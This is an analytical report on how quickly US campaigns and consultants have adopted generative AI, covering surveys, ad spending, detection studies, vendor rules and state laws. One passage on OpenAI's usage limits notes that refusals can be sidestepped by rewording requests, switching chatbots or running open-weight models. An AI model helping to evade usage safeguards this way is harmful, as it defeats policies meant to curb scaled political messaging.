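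Esterling and colleagues used a better design to test whether House offices copied website features from other offices in their state, whose members meet regularly. Websites within a state might also be similar because the districts are similar, so the researchers compared each district with its neighbors, including those across a state line. The desert district around Palm Springs, for example, has more in common with the Arizona district next door than with California's wine country. If its website still resembles those of other California members, contact among the members is the more likely reason.

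They applied this test to eleven features of 438 official websites in 2006, when 5 percent had a blog and 36 percent had video clips. They concluded that state delegations played a "perceptible, but not major" role, slightly greater among Democrats. For news feeds and how well a site was organized, they found no difference between the influence of the delegation and that of neighboring districts. Their model assumed that influence could not be negative, so they could not have found that offices avoided copying one another, and part of a small positive effect could come from that assumption.

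Organizations seem to learn modestly from their peers, and this depends on seeing what others do. Anyone can look at a rival's website, but using a chatbot to draft emails leaves no visible trace. The Republican digital strategist Eric Wilson told the Washington Post that campaigns mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts, and that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI'" (extracts in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters*, 2026). Consultants who work for several campaigns can still pass the practice along.

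AI-made advertisements are easier to copy because they are public. In Kentucky's 4th congressional district in 2026, such ads attacked both main candidates in the Republican primary. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) describes a "satirical" ad that accused Representative Thomas Massie of being in a "throuple" with two Democratic congresswomen. The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI* mentions another that showed his opponent, Ed Gallrein, repeatedly deserting President Trump. One race isn't enough to show that either side copied the other, but each could see what the other's supporters had made.

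### Vendors that supply tools and training

Technology companies can speed up adoption by doing the early work themselves, but free software alone is not enough. Facebook built profiles for House candidates in 2006, and few candidates activated them. The employees whom technology companies placed in Trump's 2016 campaign may have made more difference. But that campaign was also unusually willing to spend online, so we can't tell from it how much they contributed.

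AI companies have given Congress some similar help. Quartz (2026) reports that in 2023 the House Digital Service gave the first 40 paid ChatGPT accounts to aides from both parties. OpenAI later ran training sessions for senior House and Senate staff with the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. In the year to March 2026, ChatGPT accounted for about 88 percent of the House's identifiable spending on AI tools. Quartz links this lead to the early start, which is plausible, but ChatGPT was also the best-known chatbot outside Congress. The spending records also exclude free accounts and AI bundled into larger software contracts.

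Smaller vendors sell AI products made for campaigns. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), from Oregon's public broadcaster OPB, quotes a seller of text-message software who offers campaigns "a trained AI employee" to answer voters' questions on topics like policing and taxes. Others in the texting business told OPB that political texts are a limited, annoying tool and that AI won't improve them. It is hard to find out how many campaigns have bought such agents, and a seller's prediction that they will be revolutionary is weak evidence.

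### Falling cost

The main burden of using a free tool such as Twitter or Facebook is the staff time it takes to keep posting, and a chatbot reduces that burden. Representative Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota told Quartz that her office had used ChatGPT to build a searchable database of legislation and generate briefing memos from it, which saved "dozens and dozens of hours every week". Her estimate covers one office, and nobody seems to have measured the time saved across many offices.

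AI subscriptions themselves are cheap. In September 2026 the Washington Post found that the Republican National Committee had paid OpenAI about $9,700, more than any other political spender. That is less than twice what the median candidate for Congress spent on Meta ads late in the 2024 campaign. If campaigns use AI mainly for drafting, a campaign's budget should predict adoption less well than it did for earlier tools.

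How much AI saves on advertising depends on the size of the campaign. In Axios's *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, Republicans say AI-made ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, but cheaper production doesn't lower the price of airtime. Suppose AI cuts filming costs by 90 percent for two hypothetical campaigns. A Senate campaign that would have paid $30,000 to film an ad and $300,000 to air it saves only 8 percent of the total. A state legislative candidate who would have paid $5,000 for filming and $2,000 for online placement saves 64 percent. Cheap production therefore matters most to campaigns that previously couldn't afford a video at all. Small campaigns are also the most exposed to other people's fakes, because they often lack the staff and expertise to respond (Fortune, 2024).

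### Fear of backlash and of losing control

A new tool can embarrass politicians even if it is free. Chi and Yang suggest that some hesitated to join Twitter because a low follower count would have revealed how little support they had. Online video had a worse reputation at first. According to Williams and Gulati, YouTube became notorious in politics in 2006, when videos posted by members of the public damaged several candidates and drove a few out of their races.

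AI adds the risk that a campaign's software will give voters a message no one on the staff has approved. A volunteer who sends prepared texts can at worst send the wrong one, but an agent that writes its own answers might promise a voter a tax cut that the candidate opposes. A campaign can avoid most of this risk by having a person check every message, but it then loses much of the saving in staff time. Campaigns might therefore adopt AI for drafting sooner than for automated conversation. The Republican operative who told Axios about AI agents that would phone voters described them as still to come.

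Fear of backlash may shift public use of AI from campaigns to outside groups more than it reduces that use. Political consultants told the Washington Post that they expected campaigns to leave more AI-made material to super PACs as the election approached. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant who used to work for Meta, compared this to negative advertising, which voters say they dislike and which campaigns often leave to outside groups. A survey of candidates' own campaigns would miss AI use that shifted to these groups.

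### Do voters punish AI-made ads?

Voters seem to distrust ads that carry an AI label. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested such labels, and Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect* reports that a label reliably lowered an ad's credibility, even if the ad had been made in the traditional way. At least part of the penalty must therefore come from the label itself. The association's members have to comply with labeling laws and have an interest in showing that labels do harm. Still, the Washington Post cites other studies in which voters were less likely to trust messages they knew AI had generated.

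People can lose trust in a message without turning against the candidate. Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke studied this in 2024 through a representative survey and two experiments, with 7,635 Americans in all. They distinguished between using AI to run a campaign, to reach voters and to deceive them. People objected most to deception, and reading about it increased support for stopping AI development, but it did not make people think much worse of the party responsible. The researchers concluded that public opinion would not give parties enough reason to avoid deceptive AI.

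Deception can hurt a campaign more in a real race than in an experiment, because a real opponent can call attention to it. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake in which Senator Jon Ossoff appeared to say he had only seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff's campaign called it an act of deception and told reporters that Georgians don't take well to people who lie to them. Collins defended the ad by saying his team was doing it "just like the White House". No one has shown how many votes, if any, such an exchange changes.

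The penalty also depends on voters knowing that a campaign used AI. More than 70 percent of the AI-made campaign video ads that researchers identified in 2026 had no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Fear of backlash should therefore slow labeled, public uses far more than private ones, such as drafting a letter with a chatbot. A labeling law could discourage honest campaigns from using AI but have little effect on campaigns willing to hide it.

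### Campaigns rarely learn what worked

A campaign makes hundreds of decisions but gets only one election result. A candidate who wins by four points after trying AI-written mail can't tell whether the mail gained a point, lost one or did nothing.

A campaign could run an experiment, but persuasion is expensive to measure. Suppose a message moves support by one percentage point from about 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, a campaign that compares people who received the message with people who did not needs about

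n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

survey answers in each group, or about 78,000 in all. If one person in fifty answers the survey, the campaign has to contact nearly four million people, which is about five times the population of a House district. Surveying the same people before and after the message reduces the number, but few House campaigns could afford even that.

Experience does not seem to make up for the missing feedback. In *Political Practitioners Poorly Predict Which Messages Persuade the Public* (2024), David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and two colleagues tested 172 campaign messages on 21 issues in survey experiments, then asked more than 1,500 political practitioners to predict which ones had persuaded people. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and highly experienced ones were no more accurate than the rest. Members of the public did about as well,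 once the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate how much messages persuade.

Weak feedback on whether a tool works can slow the adoption of a good one, because its users can't prove its value to anyone else. It can also keep an ineffective tool in use, since no one can prove that it fails, and a campaign may buy it because a rival has. The effect should be smaller in fundraising, where donations show which appeal worked, as they did with direct mail. If feedback matters, campaigns will probably learn to use AI well to raise money before they learn to use it well to persuade voters.

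Some vendors now sell a substitute for feedback. Republican campaigns are using Aaru, which builds a pool of AI agents to stand in for an area's voters and polls them on candidates, events and draft ads. MiroFish, another tool that Axios describes, forecasts how opinion would respond to an event such as the end of a war. Simulmatics sold the Democrats a similar idea in 1960. Campaigns can now get answers much faster and more cheaply than from a conventional poll. Republicans who have used Aaru say it represents local voters well, but they have the same trouble judging results as everyone else. If the simulated voters are wrong about which messages persuade, campaigns will gain false confidence in their messages.

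Most campaigns also shut down before they can use what they have learned, as Romney's did after Orca failed. Consultants and parties last longer, which is another reason to expect them to adopt AI before the candidates they serve.

### Party rules and party attitudes

The Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows them to use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official told Axios that Gemini fits well with the committee's existing tools and that staff had used AI more in 2026 under the new policy. The rule restricts which chatbot staff can use, but it may have encouraged cautious employees to use AI by officially approving one. It applies to the committee's own staff, so it is weak evidence of what Democratic candidates do.

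Democrats have been slower than Republicans to use AI in their campaigns, particularly in ads. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, told Rogelberg that the parties' different attitudes toward AI explain the gap. Campaigns are slow to adopt new technology, he said, because they worry about ethics and how their own supporters will react. Trump and other Republican leaders have openly backed the AI industry, so Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favorably to an AI-made ad. Democratic operatives gave Axios other reasons, including worries about privacy and their own jobs.

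Spending by congressional offices complicates this account. House Democrats spent $54,165 on AI tools in the year to March 2026 and House Republicans spent $15,782, according to CNBC figures that Сизов (2026) cites in *ChatGPT найчастіше використовують американські конгресмени*. Stan (2026) observes in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* that the party with the loudest skeptics spent the most. A few offices with many paid accounts could explain much of the difference, and the records don't include free accounts. But Democrats are evidently willing to pay for AI when the work stays inside the office. That fits Ridout's explanation, which concerns how supporters react to AI they can see, better than a general Democratic dislike of the technology.

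Democratic and Republican voters may also be closer in their attitudes toward AI than the parties' behavior suggests. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed building data centers in their area. The poll is only indirect evidence, because people can object to a data center's noise or electricity use and still not mind an AI-made ad.

Party gaps in adopting earlier technologies did not last, and they did not always favor the same side. Democrats led on Facebook in 2008 and Republicans on Twitter in 2010, while the parties were level on YouTube. Williams and Gulati thought Facebook suited the Democrats' style of grassroots organizing, but by 2012 the parties no longer differed in Facebook adoption. Harbath told the Washington Post that people on the left were already asking why they weren't using AI if the right was. If AI follows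 the earlier pattern, the gap should narrow within a few elections, though neither Facebook nor Twitter was itself politically controversial when campaigns adopted it.

### What AI companies allow

Facebook wanted candidates to campaign on its site, but OpenAI forbids some of the most obvious campaign uses of its products. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and the company can restrict violators' accounts. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* allows campaigns to use the tools for internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation and administrative work. Tech Policy Press noted that the company's formal policy goes further, banning any use for political campaigning. A campaign lawyer could reasonably be unsure whether a single fundraising email is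 everyday writing or campaign messaging.

Many campaigns have subscribed to OpenAI's services despite its limits on political use. The Washington Post searched campaign finance reports in September 2026 and found that 39 congressional candidates and about 30 parties and political action committees had reported paying for a subscription. Two of the candidates said in their filings that they had used it for advertising, which OpenAI prohibits. The other 37 may have used theirs only for internal work, which it permits.

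The number 39 is also a poor estimate of how many candidates use ChatGPT. Even if all 39 were nominees, they would be only about 4 percent of the roughly 900 major-party nominees for Congress. Consultants told the Post that the reports understate use, and the filing rules may be one reason. A candidate's committee has to itemize payments to a company only once they pass $200 in an election cycle, which takes eleven payments for a single $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription. Free accounts, staff members' personal accounts and consultants' subscriptions don't appear under OpenAI's name either.

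OpenAI enforced its limits unevenly. In late July and early August, Post reporters asked ChatGPT to write fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When they repeated the request about a month later, it refused. It also wrote a fundraising email for a particular candidate, then declined to write one later the same day. In late October, less than a week before the general election, OpenAI opened an election "war room" to watch for use that broke its terms (Parks 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*).

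A determined campaign can easily get around a refusal by rewording the request, trying another company's chatbot or running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. The terms probably do more to deter organizations that care about their reputations, and to deter large, steady use through a single account, which the company can notice more easily. Wilson complained that the rules can seem arbitrary. Under them, he said, campaign staff may work out a plan for early-childhood education with ChatGPT's help, but they may not ask it for a post that promotes the plan on social media.

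Companies that distribute ads can also set limits. *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google clarified that advertisers may not use AI to impersonate public figures, even if they disclose it. Such a rule could be harder to avoid, because a campaign can switch chatbots more easily than it can replace Google's audience. But the clarification came about a week after the midterms.

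### Law

No federal law specifically bans AI in campaigns. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided that the existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a candidate applies whatever technology someone uses. More than 30 states have laws on AI in campaign ads, most of which require disclosure. Measuring how much these laws have changed what campaigns do would require looking at the record of AI ads, but there are reasons to expect that they slow adoption only slightly.

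Many of the laws apply only if someone intended to harm a candidate, which is hard to prove. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* gives the example of Spencer Pratt, who published AI-made videos for his campaign in California without labeling them. California law may not have required a label if he did not mean to hurt an opponent or deceive voters. States often have few resources to enforce the laws, and courts have blocked two of them on free-speech grounds.

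Enforcement can also take a long time to begin. OPB (2026) reports that Oregon's disclosure law took effect before the 2024 election but was not tested until May 2026, when Mary Doyle, then a Democratic candidate for Congress, asked the state to investigate a set of campaign videos. Cautious campaigns may obey an untested law, but others have no example of a penalty to deter them. House Democrats planned to push for federal rules in 2027 if they won the House, so the law could change before the next presidential election.

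Law will probably slow some uses of AI more than others. A campaign that uses an AI agent to phone voters has to comply with the federal rules on calls in artificial voices, but no comparable rule applies to drafting a speech with a chatbot.

### Which causes AI changes

The table ranks the causes by how much AI changes them, starting with the largest change. The order is a judgment, since no study compares the causes directly.

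| Cause | What AI changes | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time and production cost | Both fall sharply for text and video | Users' reports, but no measurement across campaigns |
| Help from vendors | AI arrives inside software that campaigns already use, while some AI companies forbid campaign messaging | Good on products and rules, weak on their effects |
| Learning from peers | Drafting is hidden from rivals, though AI-made ads are not | Modest effects for earlier tools; an inference for AI |
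| Fear of backlash | The AI label itself now lowers trust | Experiments, none of which measured votes |
| Feedback | Simulated voters give fast answers of unknown accuracy | Customers' impressions |
| Law | New disclosure rules, with little enforcement so far | Good on the rules, weak on compliance |
| Party attitudes | AI is itself a political issue, but parties have differed over new tools before | Several consistent accounts, with House spending against |
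| Money and close races | Drafting gets cheaper, but reaching voters costs the same | Good for earlier tools, little for AI |
| Campaigns that close after the vote | Almost nothing | Well-documented cases |

The changes at the top of the table favor quick adoption of AI for private work such as drafting, research and data analysis. Staff time was the main cost of earlier free tools, and most of the factors that slow adoption have little effect on work that voters don't see. There is good reason to expect most organizations to use AI for these tasks near the fast end of the two-to-six-year range, or sooner.

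Public uses of AI will probably spread more slowly. AI-made ads are cheap to produce, but AI labels, supporters' attitudes and the price of airtime can still limit their use, and a campaign may prefer to let an outside group take the risk. Agents that talk to voters without supervision face the strongest obstacles, because they expose the campaign to legal risk and could give answers it hasn't approved.

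AI has the least effect on the factors that determine whether campaigns learn to use a tool well. Campaigns will still close after the vote and will still seldom find out what persuaded anyone. So even if most campaigns adopt AI unusually fast, they may not soon use it effectively.

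## How fast election campaigns have taken up AI

American political consultants have taken up AI about as quickly as House candidates took up Facebook. In spring 2025 a third of them used it every day for work, and by March 2026 more than half did. The material voters see has changed much less. Ads made at least partly with AI accounted for less than 3 percent of political ad spending in the 2026 midterms. A study of candidates' websites, social media posts and emails from 2023 to 2025 classified less than a tenth of the content as AI-made.

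Researchers once counted how many candidates had websites, but nobody has done the same for campaigns that use AI. The best figures cover consultants, ads and published content, all in the United States, so they don't show how fast campaigns elsewhere have adopted AI.

### The first experiments

Campaigns began using generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee answered President Biden's re-election announcement with a video made of AI-generated images. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) describes bolder experiments in the 2024 elections. Three presidential candidates (Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.) offered voters a chatbot that stood in for the candidate. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, and Kennedy's came back after his campaign switched to another company's model.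 Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic caller to telephone voters. None of the four won, but all got plenty of press coverage.

These cases were unusual. Jackson and Harper interviewed 20 people between October and December 2024, including consultants from both parties and vendors of political AI tools. The interviewees said political use of generative AI was still at an early stage. Twenty interviews can't show how many campaigns were using it.

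In the 2025 off-year elections, candidates in prominent races used AI more openly. John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him in person (Route Fifty, *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025). In New York, Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign posted a deepfake ad about his opponent and soon deleted it. Many other campaigns were still holding back. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact (2026) found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly.

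### How often consultants use AI

The best evidence on speed comes from two surveys by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade group with members in both parties. The AAPC Foundation's *AAPC Member Views on Artificial Intelligence in 2024* covers 200 current and former members who answered between April 22 and May 4, 2025. The AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) covers 213 members who answered between March 7 and 15, 2026.

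| Share of consultants | Spring 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work at least weekly | 59% | 83% |
| Use AI for work daily | 34% | 57% |
| Democrats who use it daily | 28% | 49% |
| Republicans who use it daily | 44% | 64% |
| Find it very effective in their work | 24% | 35% |

Each survey has a margin of error of almost 7 points. The 23-point rise in daily use is far too large to be sampling noise, but the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 32 points.

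The margin of error doesn't account for who chose to answer. The association invited its members by email and text message, and consultants who like AI may have been more willing to fill in a survey about it. If that bias was about the same in both years, it inflated each year's figures more than the increase between them. Owners and partners made up 57 percent of the 2026 respondents and entry-level staff 2 percent, so the survey barely covers the junior employees who probably do much of the drafting. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, sponsored the 2025 survey.

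By the summer of 2026, the New York Times had cited a survey in which 87 percent of campaigners and strategists used AI daily, according to Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology for the left. If daily use had kept growing at the pace of the two AAPC surveys, it would have been about 65 percent by then. The 87 percent survey may have covered a different mix of people, so it is safer not to treat it as a continuation of the AAPC series.

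Republicans led Democrats in daily use by 16 points in 2025 and by 15 in 2026. (Higher Ground Labs, citing the same association, puts the Republican lead in adoption at roughly 20 points.) If Republican use rose steadily between the surveys, it passed 49 percent around July 2025, only about eight months before Democrats reached that level. Each party's figure rests on fewer than 100 people, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer.

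### What consultants use it for

Most of the uses that consultants value are internal. The 2026 survey asked for the most valuable ways AI had helped them.

| Use | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Drafting proposals, presentations and internal client materials | 38% |
| Summarizing or analyzing research, news and transcripts | 37% |
| Brainstorming on message or strategy | 34% |
| Automating routine work such as meeting notes | 28% |
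| Writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals | 20% |
| Writing ad scripts, talking points or speeches | 19% |
| Generating videos, graphics or ad copy | 16% |
| Coding or building campaign tools | 13% |

The most common answer includes proposals to clients, which are not attempts to influence voters. Daily use of AI at work therefore overstates daily use for influence, perhaps by a lot. But the question was about value, not frequency, and a consultant might write fundraising emails with a chatbot every morning and still value research summaries more.

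Consultants mostly use the same AI products as everyone else. ChatGPT was the most common in 2026, used by 74 percent, followed by Google's Gemini at 51 percent and Anthropic's Claude at 42 percent. Claude's share had been 10 percent a year earlier. Only 9 percent used an AI tool built specially for politics, slightly fewer than in 2025. Tracking adoption through political AI vendors' sales would therefore miss most of it.

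Far fewer consultants had gone beyond chatbots. In March 2026, 13 percent actively used AI agents and another 26 percent had experimented with them. Yet 21 percent said they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so some of them were either only trying it out or didn't think of it as an agent. Eleven percent said AI was a core part of what their firm sold. Paid products were more common at larger firms. Among consultants at firms with more than 25 employees, 61 percent had enterprise or custom tools, compared with 14 percent at firms with five or fewer.

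A few campaigns have used AI much more extensively than the average consultant. Higher Ground Labs describes a June 2026 meeting about California's primary where one campaign for governor presented a canvassing app that its volunteers had built in weeks. More than 200 people used it to visit over 14,000 doors. A congressional campaign with two engineers had built its own system for canvassing, phone calls and events, and connected its database to Claude so any staff member could query it in plain language. The campaign had used the system to knock on more than 500,000 doors and make 1.5 million calls, at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. These figures come from the people who built the tools, at an event run by an investor's sister organization, so they are probably among the best results anyone had.

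### What consultants consider ethical

Consultants' ethical views have changed little as their use of AI has grown. In both surveys, large majorities accepted using AI to make small edits to an ad, such as adding a flag to the background, and using machine learning to find the most persuasive digital ads. Consultants were much less willing to accept invented people or recordings, especially without disclosure.

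| Hypothetical use | Called it ethical in 2025 | Called it ethical in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic audio of a candidate reading their own printed quote, disclosed | 42% | 48% |
| The same, undisclosed | 10% | 14% |
| Fictional voters presented as "typical supporters", disclosed | 21% | 21% |
| The same, undisclosed | 3% | 5% |

The changes are all small enough, or nearly small enough, to be due to chance. Daily users were more permissive than the rest about the disclosed audio (55 percent versus 38 percent), but that doesn't show that using AI relaxed their standards, since permissive people may have started using it sooner.

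The 2026 Senate race in Texas showed that the audio question was realistic. PolitiFact looked into AI-generated clips of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, reading aloud posts he had actually written on X. Voters are stricter than consultants about such uses. In a later poll by the association's foundation, 84 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounded like *its own* candidate (Greenwood 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

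The 5 percent who accepted undisclosed fictional voters amount to about 11 people. Accepting the practice in a survey doesn't mean they plan to use it, but one willing firm would be enough to carry out the deception, whatever the other 95 percent think.

### How much advertising uses AI

The Wesleyan Media Project began a systematic count of AI-made ads in 2026. Its researchers search for ads with an AI disclaimer, follow up on reports from the news and the ad-tracking company AdImpact, and check ads that their own coders flag as suspicious. The dollar figures are AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors paid to show the ads on television, streaming services and websites.

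| Count | AI-made ads | Spending | From Republican sponsors | With an AI disclaimer | Share of all ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cycle | Not reported | Under $50,000 | Not reported | Not reported | Almost zero |
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 48% | About 1% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads | 31% | Under 3% |
| October 11, 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 81% of ads | 27% | About 2% |
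| After the election | Not reported | $187 million | 90% of ads | Not reported | Under 3% |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the September figures from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood reports the October count and the 2024 total. The post-election figure comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), a short notice that credits the journalism institute Poynter but doesn't say who did the counting, so the figure may not belong to the same series.

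The shares in the last column are rough, because the totals for all ads are from slightly different dates. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put total ad spending at almost $3 billion by August 9, and its *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reported in late October that the total had passed $7 billion. The $187 million spent on AI-made ads is therefore at most about 2.7 percent of the final total. Spending on AI-made ads more than doubled between September and the election, but so did spending on all ads, and the AI share did not clearly rise.

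Some of the earlier growth probably came from better counting. In May the coders had just started and had not caught up with all the ads already on air. The 2024 figure may also be too low if nobody was looking as carefully that year. But much of the growth was real, because 20 of the 33 ads in the May count had first run in April or later.

The recorded share of ads with labels also fell, from 48 percent to 27 percent, partly because counting improved. Coders who search for disclaimers find labeled ads first, and find unlabeled ones only as they watch more footage. Sponsors may have become less willing to label their ads, but we can't tell from this data series.

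All these counts miss uses of AI that nobody can see or hear in the ad, such as a script drafted by a chatbot. They also overrepresent expensive ads. The 220 ads cost an average of about $620,000 each to show, so a county candidate's $50 Facebook video would probably not be counted. The true number of AI-made ads is certainly higher, though cheap ones would add little to total spending.

The total for AI-made ads counts what campaigns pay to broadcast them, so a campaign that makes a video for a few hundred dollars and pays $1 million to air it adds $1 million. The total also includes every ad in which the researchers identified AI, whether or not the ad is deceptive. According to Rogelberg, uses range from a generated handshake in place of stock footage to an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in Texas, in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented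 monologue about God and gender. The Republicans' national Senate committee made a video-game-themed ad about Democratic candidates in Michigan, Axios reports, and few viewers would have mistaken it for real footage.

Republican sponsors account for an even larger share of the spending than of the ads, with 88 percent of the spending in October. Democrats had paid for just 12 percent of the ads by then. The party gap in consultants' daily use of AI is small by comparison, as would be expected if Democrats mainly worry about how their supporters react to visible AI.

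### How much of what candidates publish is AI-made

For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber looked for AI-generated text and images in candidates' ordinary campaign material. They listed 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general and mayor in the general elections of 2023 to 2025. They found campaign websites for 8,171 of them and X accounts for 4,246, and added 2,076 campaign emails from a public archive. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to classify the text and an OpenAI model to classify the images.

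| Content | Items checked | Classed as AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Website text | 12,206 | 7.5% |
| Text of X posts | 15,714 | 8.2% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 3.7% |
| Website images | 464 | 10.5% |
| Images on X | 104,098 | 6.1% |

The text figures are the more reliable ones. Independent tests of Pangram have found few false alarms, and the researchers counted text as AI-made if Pangram labeled it AI or mixed. The main error is probably undercounting, since a detector can miss a chatbot's draft once a staff member has rewritten it. The figures for X are less reliable than those for websites because the posts are short.

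The image figures are hard to interpret because the detector makes mistakes. The researchers tested it on 340 pictures labeled in an earlier study, half of them AI-made. It wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 ordinary pictures, or 10 percent, and missed about a third of the AI-made ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 10 percent of the campaign images on X even if none were AI-made, but it flagged only 6.1 percent. Its false-alarm rate on campaign images must therefore have been lower than in the test, but nobody knows how much lower. The true share of AI-made images could be well under 6 percent or somewhat above it.

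AI-made content increased between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures, but not between 2023 and 2024. In mayoral races, the increase came a year earlier. Few states elect legislators in odd years, and the only US House races in 2025 were special elections, so part of the 2025 increase could reflect where the elections took place.

Incumbency was the strongest predictor of AI content. Incumbents' material scored about 20 percent lower than challengers' on the researchers' scale, after they adjusted for party, funding, type of race and state law. Challengers may be keener on new tools, as they were with early websites. A more mundane explanation is that an incumbent can reuse a biography and policy pages written before ChatGPT existed, while a new challenger has to write them from scratch.

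Candidates with about $238,000 scored only 4 percent higher than candidates with about $20,000. This supports the expectation that a campaign's budget would matter less for AI than it did for earlier tools. Republicans scored 5 percent higher than Democrats, a much smaller gap than the one in advertising.

Hardly anyone disclosed using AI. The researchers found one website that mentioned it. They also manually checked 505 X posts with images the detector had flagged, and none disclosed AI use, though some of those images were presumably false positives.

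### Whether state laws reduce it

By 2025, 26 states had passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require campaigns to label it. In a simple comparison, candidates in states with a ban had about 15 percent more AI content than candidates in states with no law, and those in states with a labeling rule had about 6 percent more. The laws are unlikely to have caused the difference, since legislators may have acted because campaigns in their states were already using AI.

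Gueorguieva and colleagues therefore also compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, using states without a new law to account for the national trend. They found no difference for all offices combined. Federal candidates produced modestly less AI content under a law, but state and local candidates did not. Because the researchers tested the three levels of office separately, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of at least one such result even if the laws had no effect at any level. They caution that the federal result doesn't show that the laws changed anyone's behavior.

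The state laws give most campaigns little reason to change. Nearly all apply only to deceptive material, usually in the last one to four months before an election, and a chatbot's draft of a candidate's biography does not count as deceptive. In the 2026 AAPC survey, most consultants knew about the laws but had not changed how they worked, which fits this explanation. A better test would count only deceptive items, but a person would have to judge each one.

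### AI that texts voters

Some campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, despite the risk that it will give answers the campaign hasn't approved. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The model replies to each voter individually and records what that voter cares about. Some campaigns also use it to try to change voters' minds. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day.

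Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used such a system in the autumn of 2026 even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". He called this probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He used the system because he thought it would help more voters feel that someone was listening to them. A candidate who is far behind and short of volunteers risks little by trying a tool like this and could benefit a lot.

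CBS News reports that a growing number of campaigns are trying AI texting, but no one has published a count. The closest figure comes from Gueorguieva and colleagues, who examined spending reports for 2023 to 2025 and found that 18 candidates had paid Prompt.io, a text-messaging company. The payments don't show whether AI wrote any of the messages. AI texting has therefore spread beyond its first use, but it is impossible to say how far.

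### How AI compares with earlier tools

| Measure | Earlier tools | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Within 2 years for cheap, public-facing tools | About 5 months |
| Majority use | 2–6 years for cheap, public-facing tools | Under 2.5 years among consultants; unknown among campaigns |
| 10-to-90 time | About 3 years for Facebook, 11–15 for websites | About 3–4 years for consultants' regular use |
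| Share of ad spending | Online ads: 2–3% in 2016 | AI-made ads: under 3% in 2026 |

Most consultants were already using AI when they were first surveyed. By spring 2025, less than two and a half years after ChatGPT came out, 86 percent had tried it for campaign work. That is at or near the fast end of the range for earlier tools, and close to the roughly two years House candidates took to adopt Facebook.

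The two AAPC surveys also give a rough estimate of how fast regular use spread. Assuming a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, daily use takes 4.0 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of consultants, and weekly use takes 3.1 years. On these curves, weekly use passed 50 percent around January 2025 and daily use around December 2025. Both curves reach 10 percent in the second half of 2023, which is believable for a product released in November 2022.

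These estimates are imprecise. Sampling error alone gives a range of 2.8 to 7 years for daily use and 2.3 to 5 years for weekly use. If only 80 percent of consultants will ever use AI daily, the 4.0-year estimate for daily use falls to 3.2 years. Two surveys are also too few to check whether adoption follows a logistic curve. Still, the data make it unlikely that regular use among consultants is spreading as slowly as websites did among House candidates.

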